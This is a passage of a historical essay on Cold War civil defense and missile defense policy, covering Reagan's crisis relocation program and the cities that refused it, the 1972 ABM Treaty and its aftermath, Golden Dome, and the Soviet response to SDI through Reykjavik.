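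FEMA's plan for 1983 to 1989 would cost $4.2 billion. Blast shelters for 4 million key workers and protection for industrial machinery might cost up to $6 billion more. For the first year, FEMA requested $252.3 million and Congress appropriated $147.9 million. GAO's figures for the main parts of the relocation program show what Congress did not fund.

| Part of the program | Seven-year cost | Requested for 1983 | Appropriated for 1983 |
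|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation planning | $307.8 million | $14.3 million | $8.7 million |
| Survey of shelter space | $69.4 million | $12.1 million | $4.0 million |
| Food, water and medical supplies | $1,174.0 million | $1.1 million | None |
| Ventilation kits | $115.6 million | $1.2 million | None |
| Instructions to the public | $34.5 million | $2.2 million | None |

Congress was paying people to write evacuation plans but not to stock the shelters where the evacuees would live.

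### The administration's case

Reagan had chosen the program at a National Security Council meeting on December 3, 1981. According to the minutes, *Monitoring Overseas Direct Employment (MODE) and Civil Defense* (1981), the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that if the Soviets evacuated their cities before a nuclear war, they would lose 15 million people and the United States would lose some 150 million. An effective American program could reduce the U.S. loss to less than 40 million. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had estimated much higher Soviet losses in 1978, but even its estimate left a gap between Soviet and American losses large enough to make Kahn's evacuation scenario look like a practical danger.

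Reagan asked whether evacuating cities was practical and how anyone could care for all the evacuees. Edwin Meese, his counselor, replied that it would be "just like a weekend in New York State." Meese also said that the most important thing about the program at that point was its psychological advantage. Reagan then approved the middle of three options, which put off a decision on blast shelters.

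In a March 1982 public statement, included in the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Defense and the Effects of Nuclear War* (1982), FEMA argued that relocation would save lives, help with natural disasters and make war less likely. FEMA said relocation would help persuade Soviet leaders that an attack "would be worse for them than for us," and make it harder for them to coerce the United States in a crisis. In his directive, Reagan similarly called for civil defense to help maintain the perception that the strategic balance favored the United States.

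Officials who had to explain the program locally made a more modest claim. Russell Clanahan of FEMA said civil defense might deter an attack by denying the Soviets "a disparity in vulnerability." He was describing a way to match a Soviet evacuation, whereas the statement and the directive described an advantage. By the Joint Chiefs' figures, relocation could not provide one, because even an effective program could leave American deaths more than twice as high as Soviet deaths. Matching a Soviet evacuation was the better argument, and it gave Moscow less reason for alarm.

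### Cambridge, Boulder and the other refusals

Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first to refuse. The plan for the city was to send about 100,000 people to Greenfield, a town of 20,000 about 100 miles to the west. Garcia explained in *The Civil Defense Solution* that the evacuation would take about 60 hours. Cars would leave at half the usual rush-hour rate, and the Boston to Greenfield train would make extra trips for people without cars. Each evacuee would have about 20 square feet of floor, and few would have beds. Evacuation would be voluntary. A FEMA survey had found that 95 percent of Greenfield's families were willing to take in a family from Cambridge.

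The city council held a hearing on the plan in March 1981, which the student newspaper reported in *Councilors Debate Nuclear 'Threat'*. Councilor Saundra Graham called the plan "a farce" and said that people would get stuck in traffic before they reached the highway. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had helped build the wartime atomic bombs, said that those who escaped would die more slowly. A state planner named Forbes answered that the Soviets had a similar plan. He said that if Americans could also move their people, they would restore the balance of power and probably never have to use the plan.

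On March 16 the council told the city's civil defense director to stop planning the evacuation and to campaign for nuclear disarmament and the SALT II arms treaty, which the Senate had not ratified. McKibben's *Cambridge To Advocate Disarmament* quotes from the two measures before the council. In one, Graham proposed asking the state to prepare a pamphlet on nuclear devastation and to urge citizens to write to their representatives about arms talks. In the other, Councilor David Wylie proposed asking the city manager to "hold in abeyance further distribution" of the evacuation plan. Wylie also proposed a publication explaining why only disarmament by every nuclear power could protect Cambridge.

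Wylie hoped the federal government would have to either convince the council it was wrong or watch other cities follow. The city distributed about 30,000 copies of its pamphlet that summer and printed 10,000 more, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Reprints Civil Defense Brochure*. Requests came from as far away as Seattle. Seattle's government later rejected crisis relocation too, although the pamphlet may have had nothing to do with that. By November, dozens of cities and towns had asked for copies so they could try something similar, the Crimson reported in *Deciding the City's Foreign Policy* (1981).

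In Colorado, the Boulder County commissioners voted on March 1, 1982, to stay out of a plan that a Denver-area committee had prepared and approved. District Judge Kane's order in a federal lawsuit that September records the vote in its chronology but doesn't give the commissioners' reasons. An archival collection, *Boulder County (Colo.) nuclear emergencies guides*, includes a 16-page pamphlet on the probable consequences of nuclear war, with a declaration that residents could adopt calling for a search for an end to the threat. It also includes a leaflet on the emergency plan for Rocky Flats, a nearby nuclear weapons plant. County residents were therefore receiving information about a radiation emergency plan around the time their commissioners rejected a plan for war.

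GAO reported that 39 local governments had rejected crisis relocation or other key parts of the program by June 1982, including those of New York, San Francisco, Houston and Seattle. Clanahan gave Garcia a much lower figure that month, 11 of about 3,000 cities. Even the higher count is little more than 1 percent of the jurisdictions that needed plans, though it may have missed later refusals. In October, the Santa Cruz Sentinel's *Ghio criticizes City Council refusal to plan for nuclear war relocation* (1982) reported criticism of another refusal in California.

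### The reasons they gave

GAO did not break down the 39 refusals by reason. In the cases with a fuller record, the main objection was that evacuation would not work. Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982) reported that cities and counties following Cambridge had rejected their plans as "deceptive and unworkable." According to the Christian Science Monitor's *In short (3)* (1981), the Cambridge council reasoned that one bomb could destroy the city within seconds, so the only effective civil defense was to prevent the war.

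This objection was stronger in some places than in others. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that evacuation might be impossible in the crowded corridors from Boston to Washington and from Sacramento to San Diego, which had tens of millions of people and few places to send them. It thought evacuation feasible in much of the Midwest and South. Cambridge and New York had good reason to doubt their plans, but Houston could not make the same argument about geography. The possibility that a city could be destroyed within seconds was a reason not to rely on shelters there, but it was not a reason against leaving three days earlier. A better argument against evacuation plans was that the warning might never come. Even Cambridge's civil defense director, Chester Hallice, said that without enough notice "we're all dead."

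Cost mattered more in Washington than in city halls. The federal government paid the full cost of nuclear evacuation planning, so a city that refused saved little except its officials' time. In Congress, Senator Alan Cranston led the opposition to the $4.2 billion plan, and some area congressmen called it wasteful as well as implausible.

The argument that planning makes war seem survivable, and therefore more likely, is hard to find in the local refusals. Graham came closest when she said it was wrong to tell people they could survive a nuclear attack by driving to Greenfield. She was accusing the planners of giving false reassurance. The critics of 1961 had also argued that people who believed such reassurance would accept more dangerous policies. Neither Graham nor Wylie made that claim in McKibben's account of their measures. National critics were more willing to link relocation to the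 risk of war. Dissent's *The Lie of "Crisis Relocation"* described it as part of the Reagan administration's "provocative nuclear strategy."

The largest set of local interviews also contains little sign of that fear. In *Analysis of Local Planning Interviews*, Wittenberg and Parham (1984) drew on more than 2,000 interviews that their firm had conducted while writing emergency plans for Washington, Oregon and Idaho. Many local governments there opposed plans that dealt only with nuclear war. The individual officials who resisted had no single main reason. Some were busy, new to emergency planning, unsure of their role or doubtful that nuclear planning was worth the effort. Because the firm worked for FEMA, officials might not have told its planners that the program was dangerous, though they readily told them it was a waste of time.

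### When an evacuation looks like an attack

Whatever citizens believed, the most serious danger of evacuation was that Moscow might take the emptying of American cities as a sign of a coming strike and attack first, as Waskow had warned in 1961. FEMA itself counted a Soviet evacuation as a sign of a coming Soviet strike.

FEMA's assumptions about timing make this worse. Suppose Washington orders an evacuation on a Monday purely as a precaution, and most people are out of the cities by Thursday. If Moscow notices on Tuesday and responds in kind, its evacuation takes until at least the following Tuesday. For several days American cities are nearly empty and Soviet cities are not, the reverse of the imbalance that frightened American officials. Soviet leaders would have to decide whether the Americans were being careful or were about to attack.

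The plan would have been less dangerous if the United States had promised to evacuate only in response to a Soviet evacuation. Reagan's directive contained no such limit. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group critical of the program, said the trigger was either "rising tensions" or signs of a Soviet evacuation, so a president could have ordered an evacuation before the Soviets did.

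Supporters could answer that Moscow might see crowded roads even if Washington had no plan, since FEMA's statement pointed out that many people flee a threatened area whether or not officials advise it. But unlike people fleeing out of fear, a presidential order would show that the government expected a war or wanted to be ready to fight one. Supporters also thought that being able to respond would discourage the Soviets from evacuating first. Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* argued that the gap between the two countries' civil defenses was itself destabilizing, because it could affect how hard Soviet leaders pressed Washington in a crisis. These arguments support having a plan, but they don't show that using it would be safe.

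### What the refusals stopped

A council could stop its own staff from planning an evacuation, and Clanahan conceded that planning "will simply not take place in Cambridge." But in two of the four FEMA regions that GAO visited, state planners were writing plans despite local opposition. These plans were worth little because local officials would have to carry them out.

Incomplete planning and poor preparation were bigger problems for the program than open refusal. By the end of fiscal year 1983, planners had finished 1,489 initial plans, or 47 percent of the total, but no enhanced plans. Only 5 of the 30 most populous risk areas had an initial plan. GAO blamed this partly on FEMA's decision to start with the areas around missile and bomber bases, and partly on the states, which tended to do the smaller and easier plans first. Where plans were finished, officials were doing little to prepare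 to use them. Virginia had assigned some of its counties to receive evacuees from Maryland and Washington, D.C., with almost no coordination among the three governments. Some plans relied on highways that the Defense Department might have closed to civilians.

The refusals show that telling people they could survive a nuclear war might turn them against the policy. In Cambridge, an official evacuation plan led to a publicly funded campaign for disarmament, the opposite of the complacency that the professors had predicted in 1961. But Cambridge was unusual. One councilor described its council as one of the few local legislatures in the world with its own foreign policy, and its ballot that November included questions about El Salvador as well as nuclear weapons. The evacuation plan probably gave people who already opposed nuclear weapons an occasion to act. In the hundreds of places that accepted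 a plan and ignored it, people seem to have been neither reassured nor outraged.

### From evacuation plans to all-hazards planning

Local officials were much more interested in floods, storms and industrial accidents, and FEMA gradually adapted to their priorities. In late 1982 it proposed an Integrated Emergency Management System, which organized plans by tasks common to many disasters, such as warning, evacuation and medical care. FEMA told GAO that the system would not replace the seven-year plan.

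The old funding rules had made such planning awkward. In *Consolidation Of Federal Assistance Resources Will Enhance The Federal-State Emergency Management Effort* (August 1983), GAO counted 15 separate FEMA programs for planning and preparedness. A planner whose salary came from the nuclear program could not officially work on anything else. FEMA let two states combine some of the money as an experiment, and they coordinated their work better. But GAO warned that states given this freedom had moved resources away from some federal goals. GAO (1982) had already found that local governments might not use federal emergency management money for national civil defense. A state or city that disliked nuclear planning could therefore neglect it without a public vote.

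The new approach also made nuclear planning easier to accept. Wittenberg and Parham's firm wrote more than forty state and local plans, some purely nuclear and others covering many hazards. All of them included nuclear sections, with provisions for crisis relocation, and local governments adopted every one. Interest rose once the plans covered emergencies that officials thought might happen. A council that adopted a general emergency plan did not have to say publicly whether its city could survive a nuclear war.

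The House voted 301 to 87 against eliminating the money set aside for defense against nuclear attack, the Heritage Foundation reported. In 1987 the White House replaced its 1982 directive with one telling FEMA to emphasize coordination with state and local governments. As the Cold War ended, governments stopped using the term "civil defense" and merged their civil defense offices into emergency management agencies, according to CNA (2026).

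## Why the superpowers limited missile defense in 1972, and what followed

In 1958 John Foster Dulles asked whether Washington and Moscow should agree not to build shelters, but nobody took up the idea. The two governments made a similar agreement about interceptors in the 1972 ABM Treaty, in which each gave up the right to defend its whole territory against missiles. Some Americans who thought missile defense was destabilizing concluded from the treaty that Moscow now agreed with them. Declassified records suggest that Soviet leaders had their own reasons for signing, and that Nixon had wanted a different deal.

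### Kosygin's answer to McNamara

The Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum from McNamara to President Johnson, listed three events that were forcing a decision on missile defense. The Soviets were deploying hardened ICBMs faster than estimated the year before, they had begun building a missile defense around Moscow, and China had flown a nuclear-armed missile 400 miles. A briefing to the NATO allies, *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), put the initial cost of an American system at $4 billion to $40 billion, depending on its size. The system would also need better air defenses and more shelters to be fully effective.

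Johnson wanted to try negotiating first. In February 1967 the British raised the subject with Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in London. Notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) record that he was astonished. He thought the Americans were asking why anyone should build defenses when missiles were cheaper, and he called this a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way." If every country could perfect its defenses, he said, nuclear war would be neutralized and mankind could live in peace.

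McNamara made his own case to Kosygin that June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin had already told the British that he fully understood how one side's defenses stimulated the other side's offensive weapons. He had also said he did not want to build defenses, because they were very costly. But he objected that if both sides stopped building them, the money would go into more missiles.

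At Glassboro, Kosygin said he would agree to limits only if they covered offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara replied that he had meant both, and Johnson repeated the point that afternoon. According to Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, the official American record, Kosygin was still "shocked" that McNamara had compared the two kinds of weapon by price. Kosygin also said that cutting military budgets was academic while the Vietnam War continued. Johnson repeatedly asked for a time and place for talks but did not get one.

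### Sentinel, Safeguard and a tied vote

In San Francisco in September 1967, after warning against a heavy missile defense, McNamara announced a light one against China, later named Sentinel. Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had been pressing for a missile defense. Burr (2000) explains in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* that justifying the system as a defense against China let Johnson satisfy them without provoking Moscow, and that the Chiefs could hope to expand it later.

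The Chinese threat was a weak justification for the system. In 1965 a panel of presidential science advisers had pointed out that China might put its money into submarine or cruise missiles instead of ICBMs, and that the United States could destroy a small Chinese ICBM force in a preemptive attack. The panel also worried that allies would think Americans were abandoning them for a "Fortress America." The British defense minister, Denis Healey, told McNamara privately that he didn't believe the Chinese argument and expected the system to worsen the arms race.

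Sentinel also faced opposition at home. The Army wanted some of its sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities, and suburban residents protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. The protests brought a larger audience to the scientists who were making an argument about first strikes, though most residents were not making that argument themselves. Nixon ordered a review soon after he took office. The resulting program, Safeguard, still had 12 planned sites, but the first two would be beside Minuteman missile fields in Montana and North Dakota, far from any suburb. The Senate split evenly on Safeguard in August 1969, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

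Officials soon learned that Safeguard might not work. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House that it thought the system was technically unworkable, partly because the radars could not tell warheads from decoys. Nixon guessed that the company was really worried about its scientists and its public relations. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides reported that in the worst case forecast for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more of the country's 1,000 Minuteman missiles than no defense at all.

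### How the negotiators arrived at two sites

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each side limit its missile defenses to its capital. According to Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. The Soviets liked the idea because it let them keep the defense they were already building around Moscow. The White House then spent two years trying to back out of the proposal.

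| Date | American proposal | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | Each side defends only its capital | Interested, then firmly in favor |
| August 1970 | No missile defense at all, as an alternative | Still preferred capitals only |
| March 1971 | Four missile fields for the United States, Moscow for the Soviet Union | Thought it absurd |
| July 1971 | Each side chooses its capital or three missile fields | Unacceptable |
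| August 1971 | Each side chooses its capital or two missile fields | By September, proposed one capital and one missile field each |

In August 1971 Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the American delegation, that he had "no military rationale" for the missile-field sites. He held on to them because the administration had asked Congress for them and because they put pressure on the Soviets. He also suggested that accepting the defense of capitals had been a mistake, and said he did not know why he had made it.

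In April 1972, on a flight back from a skiing trip in Lapland, the two delegations settled which sites each side could defend. Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, suggested as a personal view that each side might defend its capital and one missile field, which had been the Soviet position the previous September. A few days later, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read the idea to Kissinger as an American proposal. Kissinger joked that Garthoff was an adviser to the Soviet delegation, but accepted the two sites.

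Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow in May. Its main limits were these:

- Neither country could build a missile defense of its national territory.
- Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around an ICBM field, with 100 interceptors at each and a radius of 150 kilometers.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.
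- New early-warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outward, so that they could not guide a national defense.
- Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardized its "supreme interests."

Congress would not pay for a site at Washington, and the Soviets did not want one at a missile field, so in 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviets kept their site at Moscow, and the United States kept its site in North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

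### What persuaded Washington

Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 that the treaty would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. Three years earlier, he had told Nixon about a different concern, the advantage of striking first. Kissinger (1969), in *Analysis of Strategic Arms Limitation Proposals*, reported preliminary results from a government study that compared possible agreements. It called the strategic relationship unstable if either side could save more than 20 to 30 million of its own people by striking first in a crisis. Officials were therefore calculating the benefits of a first strike, and nearly every agreement they considered would reduce any advantage the United States might gain from one.

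Banning both missile defenses and multiple warheads would raise Soviet retaliatory power by over 70 percent, equivalent to more than 40 million additional American deaths. Opponents of missile defense would have considered that a benefit, but Kissinger saw it as a drawback and doubted that "an American President's resolve in a crisis" would be unaffected. He called his judgments very tentative and noted that the study assumed the worst about what the Soviets would build under an agreement. But his instinct, like Kahn's, was that a president with less to lose would stand firmer.

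Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, argued harder for the strategic case than any other official. In the summer of 1971 he urged the White House to seek a complete ban on missile defenses, partly because it would leave no doubt that American missiles could reach their targets in retaliation. Nixon told him not to pursue it.

Cost mattered more in Congress than in the White House. Kissinger's staff found that American spending on strategic forces would be about the same with or without an agreement. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Nixon finally accepted the treaty because he was convinced that additional missiles could quickly overwhelm the defenses of the time. But *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at the talks, says that Nixon and Kissinger did not care about the details and wanted an agreement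 before the 1972 election.

The records fit a bargaining explanation best. By 1971 Nixon was trying to trade away Safeguard, a system that Congress would probably not have paid for anyway. Congress was reluctant because many members and the scientists who advised them believed that Safeguard would not work and would feed an arms race. Those arguments shaped the treaty, though mostly by limiting what Nixon had to bargain with. In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) for the Moscow summit, Kissinger's office expected critics to complain of "a worthless ICBM defense and useless Washington defense that no one wants."

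### What persuaded Moscow

In November 1969 Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, said that the Soviet Union had built its defense on humane grounds but now wanted to avoid a race. He also said that one side might fear that the other's thin defense would grow into "a system facilitating a first strike." In July 1971 he applied this argument to the American Safeguard system, calling its missile-field sites the "nucleus of an area defense system" because they also covered other targets deep inside the United States. Soviet negotiators thus used the first-strike argument against American defenses while keeping their own.

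The Soviets had more reason to fear missile defenses than the Americans did. Kissinger's staff pointed out that the Soviet Union had few long-range bombers and was behind in missile submarines, so interceptors would weaken its retaliation more than America's. The Soviets also doubted their own technology. In 1970 CIA analysts thought Moscow had scaled back the defense of its capital because it knew that a determined attack could exhaust or saturate those defenses. Given these doubts and Kosygin's complaint about the cost, a limit on both sides could appeal even to a government with no theory of mutual vulnerability.

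When the Soviets proposed in late 1971 that the treaty explicitly ban defense of national territory, Smith called this "evidence" that they accepted "the theory of mutual deterrence." But a few days earlier, his own delegation had suggested that the Soviets might be making a broad promise so that they could avoid detailed limits on radars and future weapons.

After the treaty, the Soviet Union kept a large civil defense program, and Moscow's missile defense could still stop a small attack by China, Britain or France. This suggests that Soviet leaders hadn't accepted that each side's civilians should remain vulnerable. In a passage that Peters quotes, the CIA concluded in the 1980s that the Soviets had never accepted mutual assured destruction and still thought that forces able to fight a war were better at deterring one. The treaty is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared an American missile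 defense, but not that they thought their own country should be vulnerable.

### How other countries reacted to Moscow's interceptors

The permitted defense of Moscow shows how rivals respond to even a small system. Both before and after the treaty, American war plans called for massive attacks on Soviet missile defenses at the start of a nuclear war (Unredacted, 2017). Britain had too few missiles to overwhelm the interceptors, so between 1973 and 1980 it spent nearly £1 billion on Chevaline, a secret program that gave its submarine missiles hardened warheads and advanced decoys. France planned hardened, multiple-warhead missiles for its submarines (Yost, 1982, *Ballistic Missile Defense and the Atlantic Alliance*). Both governments wanted the treaty to survive because a bigger Soviet defense might have made their small forces useless.

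The cause of these reactions is unusually easy to identify because British and French planners said which defenses they were trying to penetrate. The reactions cost money, and the American one would have led to more nuclear explosions near Moscow in a war. They don't show that anyone became more likely to start one.

The treaty did less to slow the growth of offensive forces than Kissinger had promised. Both superpowers kept adding multiple warheads to their missiles through the 1970s, although neither faced a national missile defense. Perhaps they would have built even more without the treaty, but Burr says only that it "may have marginally reduced" the competition in offensive weapons.

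### After the American withdrawal

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He wanted defenses against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iraq. His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had said the treaty ruled out almost any defense not based on the ground. The administration assured Moscow that Russia's thousands of warheads could still overwhelm the system. The United States eventually deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California.

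This only partly tests the critics' prediction, which concerned much larger defenses. The record on weapon numbers supports Peters's view that the withdrawal did not set off an arms race. A 2002 agreement limited each country to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, and the New START treaty of 2010 lowered the limit to 1,550. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia did declare itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty against multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but that treaty had never entered into force.

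American missile defense, however, is probably part of the reason for Russia's newer nuclear weapons, even if it is not the reason for all of them. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a heavy missile that could attack over the South Pole, a gliding hypersonic warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone with intercontinental range. He said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the ABM Treaty. Putin had an obvious interest in blaming Washington for an expensive program, and Soviet designers had begun work on gliding warheads in the 1980s, when the treaty was still in force. But the underwater drone would be an odd choice for a country that was not worried about missile interceptors.

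China had more cause for concern. In 2002 it had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, so a few dozen interceptors might have stopped much of what survived a first strike. It put multiple warheads on some of its missiles, and in 2021 researchers using satellite photographs found some 300 new silos under construction. The Pentagon's estimate of the Chinese stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Chinese officials have objected to American missile defense for decades, but the largest expansion came almost twenty years after the withdrawal. China may also have been preparing for a war over Taiwan, reacting to more accurate American weapons, or seeking equal status. Without internal Chinese records, outsiders cannot tell how many of the new silos China would have built if the United States had stayed in the treaty.

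### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a much larger defense in January 2025 and named it Golden Dome. It would protect the whole country against missiles from any source, including Russia and China, and would put interceptors in orbit, which the treaty had banned. In May 2025 he said it would cost about $175 billion and be operational in roughly three years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that a constellation of orbiting interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles could by itself cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. Congress provided about $25 billion that summer.

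Even on Trump's schedule, Golden Dome would not be finished before 2028, so in late 2026 other governments can respond only to a plan. Russia and China called it deeply destabilizing in a joint statement in May 2025. Peters replies that both countries are building missile defenses of their own and had been adding long-range missiles for years before Trump announced the program. That weakens their complaint, but it also makes it harder to interpret what they build next, because they could now describe almost any new missile as a response to Golden Dome.

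Peters's case for missile defense starts from the worry that a few well-aimed missiles could deter an undefended United States from responding. An enemy would have to launch dozens or hundreds of missiles to be sure that a few got past a good defense. That would look like all-out war and invite an all-out reply, so the enemy might decide to fire none.

This is the best argument for a limited defense, because it doesn't require interceptors that could stop everything. But it works only if the enemy gives up. An enemy already at war and losing might launch the hundreds instead, in which case the defense would have turned a small attack into a large one.

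Peters concedes that the first-strike objection "may" work in theory but says nobody has shown that a well-defended country is more likely to strike first. He also argues that Russia would not necessarily react, since money spent on beating the interceptors could not go toward replacing its losses in Ukraine. But a country that cannot afford to match a defense may be the most tempted to launch early in a crisis.

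### Do defended governments take more risks?

There is much less evidence that protection makes the protected side bolder than there is that rivals react to it. Most of the evidence for boldness consists of predictions. A 1970 paper by Kissinger's arms control panel recorded the argument that missile defense was worth building because it would let Washington take actions against a nuclear-armed China that it would otherwise "deem too risky." Peters makes a similar claim for Golden Dome, saying that American leaders "may be more willing to employ nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances" if they have credible defenses. Like Kahn's, these predictions come from supporters of protection.

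No comparable record shows a president doing something because interceptors protected him. The nearest recent case is the 2017 crisis with North Korea. Trump had threatened the country with "fire and fury," and in October he said that American interceptors could knock out a missile 97 percent of the time, though the long-range interceptors had hit their targets in just over half of their tests. This shows that a president can badly overestimate a defense during a confrontation. But the threats came before the boast, Trump did not attack, and he met Kim Jong Un the next year.

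Peters cites the first 15 years of the Cold War as evidence that a protected country stays cautious, because the United States could have destroyed Soviet forces and chose not to. But that advantage came from bombers, and the country had no missile defense. The example also covers only the decision to start a nuclear war and leaves out how hard American leaders pressed in a crisis, where Kissinger expected their vulnerability to matter.

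## How the Soviet Union responded to the Strategic Defense Initiative

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan called for the kind of nationwide defense that the ABM Treaty had ruled out. He wanted to destroy ballistic missiles before they reached American soil and so make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) formally began in January 1984 as a research program. Researchers can now read many of the Soviet papers about SDI, which makes it the best-documented case of an adversary reacting to a plan for protection. It is also an unusual case because the United States never built the defense.

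Very little of the technology for SDI existed in 1983. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, had led the panel on beam weapons in the study that planned the program. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas recalls that the study proposed $25 billion of research over five years, after which the government could decide whether to deploy anything. The panel considered lasers in orbit, lasers on the ground and particle beams, all of which needed major scientific advances. Edward Teller championed the most disputed idea, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Reagan's science adviser later called the claims for it "a pack of lies." When Yonas briefed Secretary of State George Shultz in 1985, he could promise only a long effort with an uncertain result. Reagan nevertheless told the public that a system could be ready to deploy within a very few years.

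### Andropov's charge and the scientists' doubts

Within days, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of trying to disarm the Soviet Union with a first strike and then block its reply, which is the ragged-retaliation argument. Podvig points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet interceptors. Andropov had other reasons for suspicion. The United States was improving its ability to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos and was about to put missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets at very short notice.

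Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, relies mainly on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a missile engineer who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry. The papers show that Soviet officials were much less alarmed in private than in public. The commission that oversaw the defense industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none of them about Reagan's plan. That August the Soviet Union proposed a ban on space weapons and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but it had been seeking such a ban before Reagan announced his plan.

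The same commission set up a study under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. His group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet scientists also said publicly that decoys, spinning missiles and faster-burning rockets could probably get past an American defense. These assessments make it hard to see why Soviet diplomats objected to SDI at every opportunity.

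*The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) offers an explanation for the Soviet response that most histories leave out. Soviet officials thought a laser able to destroy a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground, so they preferred the term "space-strike weapons." In a June 1985 letter to Reagan, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, warned that such weapons could carry out a disarming first strike almost instantly. Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, lent the idea some support that year when they calculated that a laser system powerful enough for missile defense could burn down a city in minutes.

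In March 1986, physicists from the U.S. National Academy of Sciences assessed for the State Department whether SDI lasers could attack targets on the ground. They thought lasers might damage parked aircraft or blind people over large areas, but would do little against missile silos. They advised that American officials could credibly say SDI had no offensive purpose, because nuclear missiles were far more effective. Gorbachev had already rejected that kind of assurance in his letter, saying that each side would judge a weapon by what it could do. The laser threat was also harder to counter than a shield against ragged retaliation, because decoys might get a Soviet missile past the shield but would not protect Moscow from a laser.

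### The Soviet program of July 1985

Soviet weapons designers were less worried about SDI than Soviet diplomats were, and many welcomed it because it helped them ask for money. On July 15, 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two large collections of projects, called D-20 and SK-1000. D-20 covered ground-based defenses, including new interceptors for Moscow and a system to protect missile silos by hitting incoming warheads with metal rods. SK-1000 covered space-based and anti-satellite weapons. The leadership wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a layered missile defense, but the decree did not commit the country to deploying one.

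On paper, SK-1000 was a huge response to SDI, but most of its projects were older than Reagan's speech. It included the Mir space station and nearly every satellite and launcher the country was developing. Podvig thinks the ministry in charge bundled them together to make their funding more secure. Designers did not always need SDI as an argument. The government approved another project, an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft, in November 1984, two weeks after the Americans tested a similar weapon. Its supporters simply said that the Soviet Union should have one too.

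Skif, the project closest to SDI, was a 1976 plan for an orbiting laser that would attack satellites. The 1985 decree ordered its builders to fly a mock-up as early as 1986. They missed that date, and by the time the spacecraft was ready, Gorbachev was asking the Americans to keep their own weapons out of space. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests, including one in which the spacecraft would release targets and track them with a laser. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the launch at the last moment. The rocket worked on May 15, but a guidance fault sent the 80-ton spacecraft into the Pacific. The failure probably spared Gorbachev diplomatic embarrassment. All work on the next version had stopped by September.

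### Reykjavik

Gorbachev wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and in October 1986 he met Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland, to propose them. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* presents four internal Soviet papers from the weeks before the meeting. In one, Soviet officials estimated that their country was roughly level with the United States in ground-based missile defense but four or five years behind in research on space-based defense. They attributed the lag partly to poorer sensors and computers. They did not expect full deployment of space-based defenses until after 2010, and they admitted that some of their information about American weapons might be exaggerated.

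A few days before the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that if it refused to compromise, the country would be drawn into an arms race "beyond our strength." He rejected a cautious draft from his military and diplomatic advisers and took a bolder offer to Iceland. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, describe its main parts:

- Both sides would cut their strategic weapons by half.
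- Both would remove their medium-range missiles from Europe.
- Neither would withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

Gorbachev also insisted that the Americans keep SDI research in the laboratory during those ten years. The two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not accept the laboratory limit. He offered to share the technology once it worked. Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even share milking machines. A Soviet adviser, Georgy Arbatov, told the negotiator Paul Nitze that the American position would require "an exceptional level of trust." The meeting ended without a deal.

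Yonas believes Reagan would have given up very little by accepting the laboratory limit. He says SDI's scientists had enough unsolved problems to stay in the laboratory for ten years, and nobody had defined "laboratory" strictly. But an agreement at Reykjavik might not have lasted. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a group of American visitors, including Henry Kissinger, later told Soviet officials that Congress would never have ratified it. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected that giving up ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces.

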